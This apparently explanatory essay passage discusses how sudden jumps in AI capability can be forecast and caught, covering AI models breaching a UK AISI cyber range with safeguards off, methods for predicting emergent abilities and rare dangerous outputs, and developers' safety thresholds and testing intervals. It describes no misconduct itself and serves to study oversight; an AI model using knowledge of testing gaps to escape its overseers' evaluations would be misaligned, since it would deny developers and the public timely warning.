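Several of the causes above could have contributed to the surprise. The narrow suite was at its ceiling, and AISI had paused its riskiest tests for part of the autumn. A model succeeded only if it recovered one administrator's password hash (a scrambled form of the password), so Sol's failures do not show how close it came. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a wrongly configured router shortened the chain by letting the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The network also had no human defenders,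 and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards.

AISI also saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which no model had done in its earlier simulated networks. But those networks contained planted weaknesses, so a model could succeed without original research, and the absence of such behaviour there is weak evidence that earlier models were incapable of it. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI considers its results a minimum.

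Jumps in test scores can overstate how much models improve in practice. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares benchmark trends with data on how OpenAI's staff use its models. From June to October 2026, the length of real research tasks that the models completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. Naam attributes the gap partly to benchmarks that favour tasks with a clear right answer.

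The size of a jump also depends on the scale used to measure it. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has equal units the way a thermometer does. In the 32-step example, going from 95% to 99% reliability adds four percentage points per step, cuts the failure rate to a fifth, and raises the chance of finishing all 32 steps from 19% to 72%. All three descriptions are correct, and a forecaster has to work out which one matters for the decision at hand.

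### Methods that forecast jumps

One approach is to make the jump happen earlier, in a smaller model. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues gave small models extra training on a task they could not yet do, and the ability appeared in smaller models than it otherwise would. The researchers varied the amount of extra training, fitted a curve to the shift, and used it to predict how large a model must be to do the task without this help. In some cases they could accurately predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computing power had the ability. The test was retrospective, since larger models had already succeeded on all four benchmarks, and a factor of four may be less than the increase in computing power from one generation to the next.

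Another method uses a small test to forecast how often a model will misbehave in wide use. A model that gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 requests will probably pass a test of 1,000 requests, then fail many times once millions of people use it. Jones and colleagues, in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), measured the probability of misbehaviour on each test request, even when it was tiny, and found that the highest probability grows predictably with the number of requests. If it is 1 in 100,000 among the first 100 requests, 1 in 10,000 among 1,000 and 1 in 1,000 among 10,000, extending the trend gives 1 in 10 among a million. Their forecasts held for up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested. The method does not predict what the next model will be able to do.

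Like Howe's alarms, both methods require someone to name the ability in advance. They can make a jump predictable if a researcher is already looking for it, but they give little warning of an ability that nobody has thought to test.

### Warning thresholds and test intervals

Developers try to deal with surprises by setting thresholds in their safety policies and testing at intervals. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model under its existing safeguards if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the next threshold. It required a comprehensive assessment after six months or a more than fourfold increase in effective compute, according to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an online discussion of the policy. The current policy provides for a Risk Report every three to six months. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*,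 these reports cover all public models and internal models that the company considers significantly more dangerous.

The margin needed between the warning level and the dangerous level depends on how much capability can grow between two tests. If a time horizon doubles every eight months, it grows by a factor of 1.7 in six months, so a warning level at half the dangerous level gives some notice. If it doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2.8 in six months, and could go from below the warning level to above the dangerous one between two reports. Testing every three months would bring the factor back to 1.7. The interval between tests therefore has to shrink as progress speeds up, with extra margin for models that break the trend, as Mythos Preview did.

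A test schedule that cannot keep up resembles a rate-induced transition, in which a system's stable state moves too fast for the system to follow. This too is only an analogy, because nobody has defined a stable state for models and safeguards together, or measured a critical rate beyond which they would fail.

Measurement error also matters for thresholds. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified one of its thresholds, for AI that doubles the rate of progress. METR's overall estimate for the company in October was a factor of about 2, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. With such a wide range, a rule that takes effect at exactly 2 could do so well before or well after the real rate reaches 2. A warning level below the threshold would help only if the company acted on the upper end of the range.

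OpenAI has moved towards tests at each stage of development. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the company's highest cybersecurity threshold, "Critical". This gave the public a warning about the model, though not about the Zero Energy test, more than three months before the results on that test. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company then began to rewrite its safety framework. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Since November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) has described a safety review before a model moves from research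 to internal use and from there to the public.

Reviews tied to development stages shorten the gap between tests during development, when a new training method would first show its effect. They are less useful for catching jumps after release. A better harness can multiply a model's score without further training. A review that ended on release day would miss that gain, and the old trigger of a fourfold increase in compute might not have caught it either. To catch such gains, developers need to retest released models whenever better harnesses appear, and to include older models so that they can compare an apparent jump in the newest model with the older models' results.
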